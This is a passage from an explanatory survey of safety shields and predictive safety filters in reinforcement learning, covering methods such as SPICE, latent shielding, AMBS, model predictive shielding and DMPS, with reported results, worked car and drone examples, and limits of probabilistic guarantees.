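On average, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the safety critic. Without two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the route, the reductions drop to 64% and 8%. The paper reports rewards only as curves, which show SPICE's reward close to CPO's and about the same as the critic's in most tasks.

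The critic was safer than SPICE in three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been too inaccurate, and that a critic can learn about dangers beyond SPICE's five-step horizon. REVEL's proofs covered whole episodes of the same tasks, but they required a hand-built worst-case model of each task.

A one-step horizon generally gave poor safety, and in the task with an obstacle beside the route, violations fell as the horizon grew. But in cruise control, on the mountain car and on the two-dimensional noisy road, very long horizons led to more violations. The speed-limit example shows how this can happen. Each further step adds 0.01 to the worst-case speed, so over *k* steps the accelerations may add up to at most 1 − 0.1*k*. If the car could not brake, a horizon of ten would force it to stop accelerating at once, and a horizon of eleven would leave no allowed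 sequence. When no sequence is allowed, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which cannot always prevent a violation.

Solving for the actions also made planning fast enough for training. The researchers tried to include another planner, MPC-RCE, in the comparison, but it averaged only 162 episodes in two days.

### Imagining futures

SPICE needs a state made up of a few meaningful numbers, such as position and speed. An agent that sees only images can use a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how that state changes with each action. The agent can then generate possible futures without a simulator. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) adds a network that labels the predicted states as safe or unsafe. The method is called latent shielding because the internal states are known as latent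 states.

At each step, the shield generates 10 or 20 futures. Each one begins with the proposed action and continues with the actions the agent's policy would choose, plus a little noise. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield tries the other actions until one passes. If none does, the agent acts at random. Because the futures follow the agent's usual behaviour, the shield spends no time on unlikely ones. But it can also reject an action that would have been safe if the agent had acted more carefully afterwards.

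The designer only has to provide a signal that reports each violation when it happens. But the agent has to commit violations before the model can recognise them. An untrained model may also label every state unsafe and keep the agent from exploring, so He et al. switched the shield on gradually. Agents trained this way collected more reward in the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start.

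The experiments used two environments. In the first, with a horizon of two steps, an agent sees an image of a grid and must reach targets without entering red squares. In the second, with a horizon of six steps, a car must drive to the edge of a cliff as quickly as possible without going over it, and its controls sometimes stick for a step. The table compares latent shielding with an unshielded agent and with an exhaustive search that had access to the real simulator.

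| Environment | Training violations: no shield | Latent shield | Exhaustive search | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

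After training, the latent shield reduced violations about sevenfold in the grids. During training, the shielded agent committed only 8% fewer violations than the unshielded agent on the randomly generated grids. The exhaustive search prevented every violation in the grids, where nothing has momentum and a one-step check is enough. It could not prevent them all at the cliff, where the car has momentum and unreliable controls, even though it examined 1,024 sequences at each step.

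The exhaustive search did reduce reward on the randomly generated grids, where its reward was 1,938, compared with 8,084 for the latent shield. An agent that never enters a red square has no experience of one, which He and colleagues suggest makes it harder for the agent's world model to represent red squares.

### Adding a critic beyond the last step

Simulating more steps would reveal more delayed dangers, but a learned model's errors accumulate. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) therefore stop simulating after 15 steps and use a safety critic to estimate what happens next. The critic can learn, for example, that a conveyor belt leads to a vat of acid, even if the vat is too far away to appear in the simulation. Their later paper extends this into a general method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS).

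AMBS generates 512 futures for each decision. A violation has a cost of *C*, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step before it occurs. For each future, the shield adds up the costs and the critic's estimate for the last state. A future counts as safe if the total is below γ²⁹*C*, the cost of a violation 30 steps (two seconds of play) ahead. The proposed action goes ahead only if at least 507 of the 512 futures (99%) are safe. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

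The check is weaker beyond the fifteenth step because the critic estimates an average cost. In the first version, γ was 0.999, so the threshold was 0.97*C*. Suppose an imagined future ends in a state that soon leads to a violation nine times out of ten. An accurate critic would estimate a cost of about 0.9*C*, and the shield would count that future as safe. The critic therefore helps the shield detect later dangers mainly when they are almost certain, as with the conveyor belt.

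Goodall and Belardinelli also prove how accurate the estimate is. If the model is perfect, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of samples satisfies

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For their setting of ε = 0.09, with δ = 0.1, 185 samples are enough. The formula does not include the horizon, so a longer horizon does not require more samples.

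When the model is learned, a longer horizon requires more accurate predictions. In every state, the predicted distribution for the next step must be within ε/*n* of the true one in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event), where *n* is the horizon. For 30 steps, the permitted error is 0.003. The number of samples required also rises to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or 740. The experiments used fewer, 512, but if only overestimates of safety count as errors, the probability of one is still at most about 13%.

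A third result gives the amount of data a model needs to be this accurate if it works by counting how often each outcome occurs. On a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, the agent would have to try each action in each cell about ten million times. Doubling the horizon halves the permitted error, which roughly quadruples this number. These are worst-case figures. A neural network may need far less data, but the proof does not show that it will. In the Atari experiments, which lasted ten million steps in total, nobody could check the model's error in every state.

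| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Reduction | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

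AMBS reduced violations in all five games without noticeably lowering the best score in any of them. A Lagrangian penalty on the same world model reduced violations in three games and increased them in the other two. But in the driving game Enduro, two agents with neither a world model nor a shield crashed less often than AMBS.

Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may have had a large effect, particularly on the scores. In the earlier paper, which used an older world model and a slightly different safety rule, shielding reduced the best score in Seaquest from 11,400 to 7,040, whereas in the later one the score rose thirtyfold. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the method and its guarantees to continuous states and actions.

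### Predicting the whole horizon at once

A critic can also replace the imagined futures completely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next *H* steps. After each practice run, they label every state by whether a fall followed within *H* steps. They give more weight to falls that came sooner, because it is less certain that a state led to a fall many steps later.

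The shield then calculates how the predicted safety would change with each motor command. If the robot's safety would drop too quickly, the shield makes the smallest correction that is enough according to its linear approximation. A single formula gives this correction, so the computing time does not depend on *H*. Several critics make the prediction together, and the shield gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. But the formula makes the correction smaller when the critics disagree, and they are most likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations.

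Ju and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated four-legged robot, with random errors in its motor commands, sudden pushes and uneven ground. The robot completed more episodes with the shield than with plain PPO or PPO with a one-step learned barrier function. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the robot tended to do worse, especially when strong pushes came on uneven ground, which it had not met in training. Predictions further ahead were harder to learn, and the shield became too cautious in conditions that differed from the training data.

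### The edge of the horizon

All these checks can allow an action that makes an accident unavoidable if the accident happens after the last step they cover. For example, a two-step check lets the car at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3 coast, even though the car then hits the wall at the third step however hard it brakes.

Repeating the check at every step does not solve the problem, because each new check has to find a sequence that reaches one step further than the previous one, and there may be no safe way to extend it. When no safe sequence is found, the exhaustive search lets the agent take its original action, latent shielding picks a random one, and SPICE and AMBS switch to a backup. If the state is unrecoverable, none of these responses can prevent the accident.

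A longer horizon is enough if it covers the longest possible delay between entering an unrecoverable state and the accident. Thomas and colleagues assume that this delay has a limit, but even where it does, as in Bowling, the delay can be too long to search. A learned critic is not limited to a fixed number of steps, but its estimate can be wrong.

The other solution is to accept only sequences that end in a state known to be recoverable, such as the car standing still in front of the wall. Suppose the shield has found a safe sequence of *H* actions that ends with the car stopped. After the car takes the first action, *H* − 1 remain, and the shield can add one more in which the car stays where it is. The shield therefore always has a safe sequence of *H* actions if its model is correct. This argument works for any horizon, and the next section describes planners that use it.

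The horizon determines how freely the agent can act. A car that must always be able to stop within three steps can never exceed speed 2. With a longer horizon, it can drive faster.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) separates safety from performance in this way. As in REVEL, the safety guarantee comes entirely from a one-step check against the invariant of a fallback controller. Looking further ahead only helps the agent choose among the safe actions.

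The agent uses Dyna-Q, which keeps a table of the expected long-term reward for each action in each state and improves it with both real and simulated experience. If the agent's policy might become unsafe within the next *N* steps, the shield copies the part of the table that covers nearby states. It then simulates many moves, including the corrections it would make, and updates the copy. The agent uses the updated values to choose its next action.

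Jin and colleagues trained the agent on small grids and then changed the grids. In one test, new obstacles blocked the usual route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the computing time per step and the length of the path relative to the shortest one.

| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Time per step (s) | Path length, closed gate | Time per step (s) |
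|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before any unsafe move | Never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 0 | Never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |
| Retraining on the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |

A simple shield that stops the agent kept it safe from the new obstacles but left it stuck in front of them forever. Looking one step ahead (*N* = 1), the agent found a way around them that was only 6% longer than the best route. Looking a second step ahead shortened the path slightly but increased the computing time by about half. At the gate, stopping was the best strategy because the gate happened to open soon. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the detour would have been faster.

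The method takes the fallback controller and its invariant as given, so someone still has to construct them. It also plans as if obstacles will stay where they are. To plan safely around a moving one, the shield would have to avoid every cell that the obstacle might reach. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either test grid.

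## Planning with a guaranteed way back to safety

A planner can simulate the agent taking the proposed action and then braking, instead of searching for a plan that ends in a recoverable state, such as a car at rest.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, built a shield on this idea. Model predictive shielding (MPS) needs a simulator, a backup policy and a set of resting states, in which the backup policy can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Each time the learned policy proposes an action, the shield does the following:

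1. It simulates the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to *N* steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a resting state without passing through an unsafe one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

For the car approaching a wall, the backup policy is full braking and the resting states are those with *v* = 0. The table shows the check when the learned policy selects coasting at speed 3.

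| Distance now | After coasting | First braking step | Second | Third | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *v* = 3, *d* = 2 | *v* = 2, *d* = 0 | *v* = 1, *d* = −1, crash | | Brake |
| 6 | *v* = 3, *d* = 3 | *v* = 2, *d* = 1 | *v* = 1, *d* = 0 | *v* = 0, *d* = 0, stopped | Coast |

The car rarely has to brake to a stop, because the shield repeats the check at every step and returns control to the learned policy as soon as one of its proposals passes.

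Bastani uses "recoverable" in the narrower sense: the backup policy itself must bring the agent safely to rest within *N* steps.

We can prove by induction that the agent stays safe. The agent starts in a resting state, which is recoverable. If it is in a recoverable state and takes the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If it takes the backup action instead, it moves one step along a safe path to rest, so the next state also has a safe path to rest. If it is already at rest, the backup policy keeps it there. In every case the next state is recoverable, and recoverable states are safe, so the agent never enters an unsafe state, however bad the learned policy is. The recoverable states therefore form an invariant of the shielded policy, but nobody has to compute it in advance.

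The proof requires an exact, deterministic simulator and a suitable starting state. For example, a car that starts at *d* = 1 and *v* = 4 will crash with or without the shield.

Reducing *N* makes the car slower but no less safe, because MPS rejects an action if it finds no safe stop. For the same reason, the shield can reject an action if the simulation takes too long.

### One path instead of a tree

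MPS simulates a single path, so its computing time grows in proportion to *N*. For a car that needs 35 steps to stop from 100 km/h, MPS makes about 35 predictions per decision, compared with the 5 × 10¹⁶ sequences in a full search tree with three actions per step. One safe path is enough to accept an action because it proves that the agent can still escape.

MPS can reject actions that are safe. If the car cannot stop in front of an obstacle, a full search might find that it could steer round it, but MPS would still reject the action. This makes no difference in the wall example, because the car cannot avoid the wall at all when full braking fails.

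How much MPS restricts the agent therefore depends on the backup policy. Bastani combines a recovery policy, which brings the agent to rest, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. A walking robot can rest by standing upright, and a quadcopter by hovering. A car's recovery policy can be to slam on the brakes, while for other machines one can be trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody has to verify the recovery policy, because the shield tests it by simulation at every step, and a poor one only makes the shield reject more actions.

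The equilibrium policy needs a proof if the resting position is unstable, like that of a pole balanced on a cart. Bastani uses a linear feedback controller, which corrects small deviations, and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller keeps the system. The computation assumes that polynomials describe the system's motion. They only approximate the motion of the cart and pole, so the formal guarantee does not strictly hold there.

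In Bastani's test, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. The learned policy stayed safe for 200 steps, the length of its training runs, and travelled further than the shielded policy. But over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A version of the shield with no recovery policy was just as safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the region around its resting states.

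### Predictive safety filters

Control theorists had already proposed a more flexible version. It comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a fixed horizon, carries out the first action and then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this into a filter for any learning algorithm. At each step, the filter looks for actions *u*₀, …, *u*_{*N*−1} that minimise

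‖*u*_L − *u*₀‖,

where *u*_L is the learned policy's proposal. Every predicted state must stay within the safety limits, and the last must lie in a terminal set, from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. SPICE also looks for a safe sequence whose first action is closest to the proposal, but it has no such condition on the final state.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes MPS as a simulation-based variant of this filter. MPS tests one fixed backup policy, whereas the filter can choose any plan that ends in the terminal set. Suppose the car is at *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, it can brake by any amount up to 1, and the learned policy proposes coasting. MPS brakes by the full amount. The filter reduces the speed by only 1/3, which leaves the car 2⅓ from the wall at speed 2⅔. Full braking from there stops it at the wall.

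This flexibility takes computing time. For a system with nonlinear dynamics, the filter has to solve a nonconvex optimisation problem at every step, and a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

The filter stays safe over time because of recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan exists at one step, a plan also exists at the next. If the known controller keeps the system inside the terminal set, one more action from that controller can extend what remains of the old plan, as with the stopped car. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may leave, as long as it stays safe. With such a set, a new *N*-step plan may not exist, so their filter plans over *N* − 1 steps, then *N* − 2, and so on. In the worst case, it follows the old plan to the end and then switches to the known controller.

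When the model is inexact, the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the safety limits for later steps and restrict the plan to states and actions where the model is accurate enough. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The terminal set contained slow movements near the hanging position. They planned 20 steps ahead, tightening every limit by 2% for the first predicted step and by 38% for the last. The pendulum reached the top after eight practice runs, about 30 seconds in total, and never broke the limits, whereas the same learning method did break them without the filter.

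Their theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough, but they set the tightening for this test by trial in simulation. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

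### The cost of a backup policy that ignores the task

A backup policy that only brakes can stop an agent from doing its job. If an obstacle blocks the direct route, MPS brings a car to a halt in front of it, even if there is room to steer round. The learned policy may then propose driving forward again, and the shield will reject it again. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as recovery regret:

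RR = E[*I*(*s*) · (*V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, π_backup(*s*)))].

*I*(*s*) is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup policy in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. *V*\*(*s*) is the best return achievable from *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the best return achievable from *s* if the agent takes action *a* first. The average covers the states the agent visits and gives earlier ones more weight.

For example, suppose that reaching a goal is worth 100, γ is 0.99, and the car could get there in 10 steps by steering. If braking now increases that to 12 steps, the regret in this state is 100 × (0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹²), or 1.8. A car that keeps braking in front of an obstacle incurs such a loss repeatedly.

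### Dynamic model predictive shielding

Banerjee and colleagues keep the safety check of MPS but change what happens when an action fails it. Their method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), first asks a planner for a better safe action. The planner looks for a sequence *a*₀, …, *a*_*n* that maximises

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + γ^{*n*−1}*R*(*s*_{*n*−1}, *a*_{*n*−1}) + γ^*n* *Q*(*s*_*n*, *a*_*n*).

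The first *n* terms are the rewards along the plan. The last is the learning algorithm's estimate of the reward the agent will receive afterwards. This estimate lets the planner account for things beyond its horizon, such as a puddle that would slow the agent down on one of two routes around an obstacle.

The planner may use only states from which the backup policy could still bring the agent safely to rest. The agent takes the first action of the plan and repeats the procedure at the next step. If the planner finds no plan, the agent takes the backup action, as in MPS.

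The safety proof for MPS therefore still holds, with one more case for planned actions, which also lead to states that have passed the recoverability check. The planner affects performance but not safety. Even if it chose at random among the actions that pass the check, the agent would still never crash. The planner can also look ahead by far fewer steps than the backup simulation, which must be long enough for the agent to come to rest.

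During training, the algorithm records each rejected action with a large penalty, and the action the agent took instead with the reward it earned. The policy thus learns from the planner how to get past an obstacle. As the policy's estimates of future reward improve, they make the planner better.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γ^*n* as the horizon *n* grows, provided that the planner can search without limit. More precisely, the loss in any state is at most

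2*B*γ^*n* + ε_*m*,

where *B* is the largest error in the estimates *Q* among the states reachable in *n* steps. The term ε_*m* is the planner's shortfall from the best plan, which disappears as its number of samples *m* increases. With γ = 0.99, a five-step horizon makes the first term only 5% smaller than no horizon at all, so accurate estimates matter more for this bound than a long horizon.

The proof also assumes that the best course of action satisfies the planner's safety condition, which may not be true. The fastest way round an obstacle may involve driving too fast to stop before hitting it, and the planner may then not consider that route. A better backup policy would help here, whereas planning further ahead would not.

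### Rotating gates and moving obstacles

Banerjee and colleagues tested both shields on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which have moving obstacles. Some of these obstacles circle on the agent's route, and others are walls that rotate around the goal, each with a small gap for the agent to pass through. The tasks use two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one that steers with two independently driven wheels. The planner looked five steps ahead. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured at the end of training.

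| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, MPS | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate | Any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates | Any direction | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick gates | Any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Circling obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
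| One gate | Two wheels | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two gates | Two wheels | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick gates | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

According to the paper's text, DMPS intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode in these tasks and MPS 124.1 times, but the figures in the paper's table average 21.3 and 90.4, which fit its headline claim of 76% fewer interventions. The average return was 11.9 with DMPS and 7.3 with MPS. Most of this difference in return comes from two tasks in which MPS earned a negative return. With circling obstacles and the two-wheeled robot, DMPS still intervened 105 times per episode, and its advantage was no larger than the typical variation between runs.

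The thick gates show why MPS struggles. Whenever the agent tried to enter the first gap, the backup policy pushed it back out, so the agent never learned what lay beyond. In many tasks, MPS intervened more often as training went on, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept coming up against the same obstacle. DMPS let the agent through early in training, though the agent sometimes wandered or got stuck between the walls until its estimates improved.

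In the five tasks without moving obstacles, neither shield had to intervene by the end of training. DMPS earned far more reward in the two tasks with a fixed obstacle, the same in two road tasks, and slightly less in the mountain car task.

Planning took 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened, which is four times too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which extends only the most promising branches of a search tree. It examined about 1,000 states per plan, whereas a full tree with ten actions per step would contain 100,000 sequences of five actions. The planner ran as unoptimised Python on a single processor core, so a faster version is plausible.

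Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planner's horizon in the task with two thick gates and the more agile robot. With a horizon of one step, the agent earned much less reward and triggered the shield far more often than with five. With nine steps, it learned faster than with five but performed equally well in the end. The one-step planner failed at the task but remained safe, because its actions had to pass the same safety check as the other planners' actions.

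All these results rely on a perfect simulator. The obstacles move in fixed circles, so the shield can predict exactly where they will be. In real traffic, a stopped car is not necessarily safe, because another vehicle may drive into it.

### Random disturbances

One simulated path is weak evidence that an action is safe if wind or friction can change the outcome, so Li and Bastani (2019) simulate many in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting state and corrects its course as it goes. The shield simulates this controller repeatedly with random disturbances and draws a box around the simulated states at each time step. It accepts the proposed action only if every box lies within the safe region and the last box also lies within a region where the agent can rest.

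With enough samples, the boxes contain the real path with high probability. But the theorem guarantees only that if the agent can probably recover now, it can probably still recover after the next step. Since a large disturbance could occur at any step, the risk accumulates. For example, if each step has a 99.9% chance of avoiding failure and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure is only 37%.

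Computing new boxes at every step took too long, so Li and Bastani computed them once, from a single starting state, and reused them. Reusing them breaks the formal guarantee, but the robust shield had no violations in 150 runs on each of three simulated tasks. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% per run. Ordinary MPS was only slightly safer than no shield. On the hardest task, a vehicle steering among obstacles, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

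Reachability analysis avoids sampling by calculating a set that contains every state the system might enter. Potteiger, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, made this fast enough for a small onboard computer. A symbolic planner sets waypoints for a quadcopter, and a learned policy flies it between them. The reachability software chooses intermediate goals between the waypoints and checks that the policy's actions are safe. In an environment for which the policy had not been optimised, the quadcopter completed a long route at least 1.7 times faster than with a state-of-the-art alternative, while staying safe and meeting its real-time deadlines.

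### Learning the model, the backup policy and the limits

All the methods described so far require someone to supply a model, a backup policy and a list of unsafe states. Researchers have recently tried to learn each of these instead.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that plans with a learned model. Several neural networks predict the next state, and the filter accepts only plans that stay where the networks largely agree. Without this condition, a filter can choose a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong. The method still needs an initial controller with a safe terminal set, but it enlarges the set during training by adding states from successful plans. On a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a simulated drone with 12 state variables, it had fewer violations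 than an earlier neural filter and earned about as much reward as learning without a filter. The tests used simplifications that break the formal guarantee, and the filter does not yet run in real time. Computing time is also a problem for the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, where the safety checks take most of the training time if the shield runs at every step.

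*RECREG* (2026) learns the backup policy alongside the task policy. The backup policy only has to be good enough from the states where the agent starts, not the safest possible. As the backup policy improves, the shield can leave more decisions to the task policy.

In an unfamiliar place, the resting states also depend on where the obstacles are. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies constructing a valid terminal set at run time as the main difficulty. *SAFTER* (2026) builds one from laser measurements by requiring every detected point to lie outside an enlarged ellipse around the robot, with an allowance for any motion that remains after the backup policy takes over.

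Pflueger and Everett (2025) propose a shield that needs no list of unsafe states in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*. The shield accepts an action only if a planner can find a way back from the next state to the current one in a simulator. They assume that unsafe states are inescapable, as when a robot has tipped over and cannot get up, so an agent that can return to a safe state cannot have entered an unsafe one. Because the shield repeats this check at every step, each new state has a path back to the safe state where the agent began.

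In a cart-and-pole task that rewarded the agent for letting the pole lean, plain PPO broke the safety limit in 77.3% of training episodes. With the new shield, it never did, and its final reward was nearly the same (534 instead of 542). In a second task, where the agent had to reach a goal beyond a sinkhole, the shield reduced violations from 4.6% of episodes to none and the reward from 959 to 843. With a shield given the true safety limits, the reward was 782, a difference within the variation between runs.

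The planner only has to return to within a set distance of the current state, called the tolerance, because a sampled path will rarely reach that state exactly. In a test with 15 obstacles, Pflueger and Everett compared the shield's decisions with the true limits over 300,000 short random drives. The shield wrongly rejected about 264,000 actions at a tolerance of 0.075 and about 28,000 at 0.15, but it never accepted an unsafe action. If the tolerance were larger than the distance the agent covers in one step, the shield would accept every action, because the agent would still be within the tolerance after acting and would count as having already returned.

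Because this shield checks only whether the agent can go back, it can also block safe actions and accept unsafe ones. The car in the wall example cannot reverse, so the shield would never let it move forward, even with plenty of room to stop. If a car can back away after hitting a pedestrian, the shield would accept the action that caused the collision unless the simulator treats the collision as irreversible.

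## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are uncertain

When wind, ice or other traffic makes every action risky, even standing still, a rule against all unsafe actions would leave the agent with no permitted action. A designer could instead accept a small risk at each step, but these risks add up, as they do in robust model predictive shielding. A risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of an accident within 1,000 steps.

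To keep the chance of an accident below 5% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must be about 0.00005. Over an unlimited run, any constant risk above zero makes an accident almost certain. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues note in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the long-run probability of a violation is often one. An agent can keep that probability below a lower limit forever only if its risk per step shrinks quickly enough, for example because it eventually reaches a state where it can stay safe.

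### From an overall limit to a test for each action

A probabilistic specification requires that the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run from the starting state *s*₀ is at most a threshold ν. Setting ν = 0 gives the absolute rule.

To judge a single action, a shield can use two quantities. *V*_min(*s*) is the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from *s*. *Q*_min(*s*, *a*) is the lowest probability achievable if the agent takes action *a* first:

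*Q*_min(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*_min(*s*′), summed over the possible next states *s*′.

One common design, the δ-shield, blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. It allows action *a* in state *s* only if δ · *Q*_min(*s*, *a*) ≤ *V*_min(*s*), where *Q*_min(*s*, *a*) is the risk of *a* and *V*_min(*s*) is the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, an allowed action may be at most twice as risky as the safest. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, whatever the value of δ. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

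*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a test can let the total risk exceed the overall limit. The paper's example is abstract, but it could describe a drone on a delivery route. The drone can take two shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of a crash, or fly a safe detour around each one. It must then make a final crossing that also has a 10% risk. Suppose the overall limit is 20%.

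| Route | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.1 | Yes |
| Either shortcut alone | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | Yes |
| Both shortcuts | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 | No |

At the first shortcut, *V*_min is 0.1 and *Q*_min for the shortcut is 0.19. If the drone survives, both values are the same at the second shortcut. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows both shortcuts, and the drone exceeds the limit. A stricter δ, such as 0.6, blocks both, although taking one would be acceptable. No value of δ allows exactly one, because the shield does not track what the drone did earlier. A shield with memory could allow the second shortcut only if the drone skipped the first.

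An absolute threshold on each action has the same problem. If the shield allows any action with a *Q*_min of at most 0.2, it also allows both shortcuts. The total risk can be even higher when an agent takes small risks repeatedly. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff where each step has a 1% risk of a fall, and it could always step away to safety. Every step passes a threshold of 0.01, but after 100 steps the agent has probably fallen.

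The TempestPy library by Pranger and Könighofer uses an absolute threshold of this kind. If no action meets it, the shield allows only the least risky ones. The library comes with MiniGridSafe, an extension of the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds that adds slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model automatically, so users don't have to write one.

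Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a world where the agent could slip into lava. The shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and had few violations, while the unshielded agent kept falling in. In a second world, they set the threshold to zero and modeled an adversary patrolling the grid as an opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary. With a threshold of zero, checking each action also protects the whole run, because the risks add up to zero. The software has to list every state of the model, so it only works for small state spaces.

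### Why no shield can do everything

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the overall limit ν and would not interfere with a policy that is already within it. The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both when ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do both.

The proof for ν = 0.5 needs only one random event. Suppose the wind carries a drone to the east or west side of a building with equal probability. On each side, one action never causes a crash and the other always does. A policy that crashes on only one side has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, while a policy that crashes on both sides has a risk of 1.

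Now suppose that the drone is on the east side and its policy chooses the crash. There are two cases:

- If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the policy that crashes in the east and is safe in the west. That policy was within the limit.
- If the shield allows the choice, it has to block the crash in the west, or a policy could crash on both sides. But then it interferes with the policy that is safe in the east and crashes in the west, which was also within the limit.

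The example uses certain crashes to keep the arithmetic simple, but the argument also works for a strict limit such as ν = 0.1. In this case, the wind could have a 5% chance of carrying the drone to each side and a 5% chance of crashing it immediately, and otherwise bring it home safely. A policy that crashes on one side then has a risk of 10%, and one that crashes on both has a risk of 15%.

Enforcing the limit is difficult because it applies to all the paths the drone might take, while the shield observes only one. When the drone is in the east, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the west. Predicting further ahead would not help, because the shield can already predict exactly what will happen after each action in the east.

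### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

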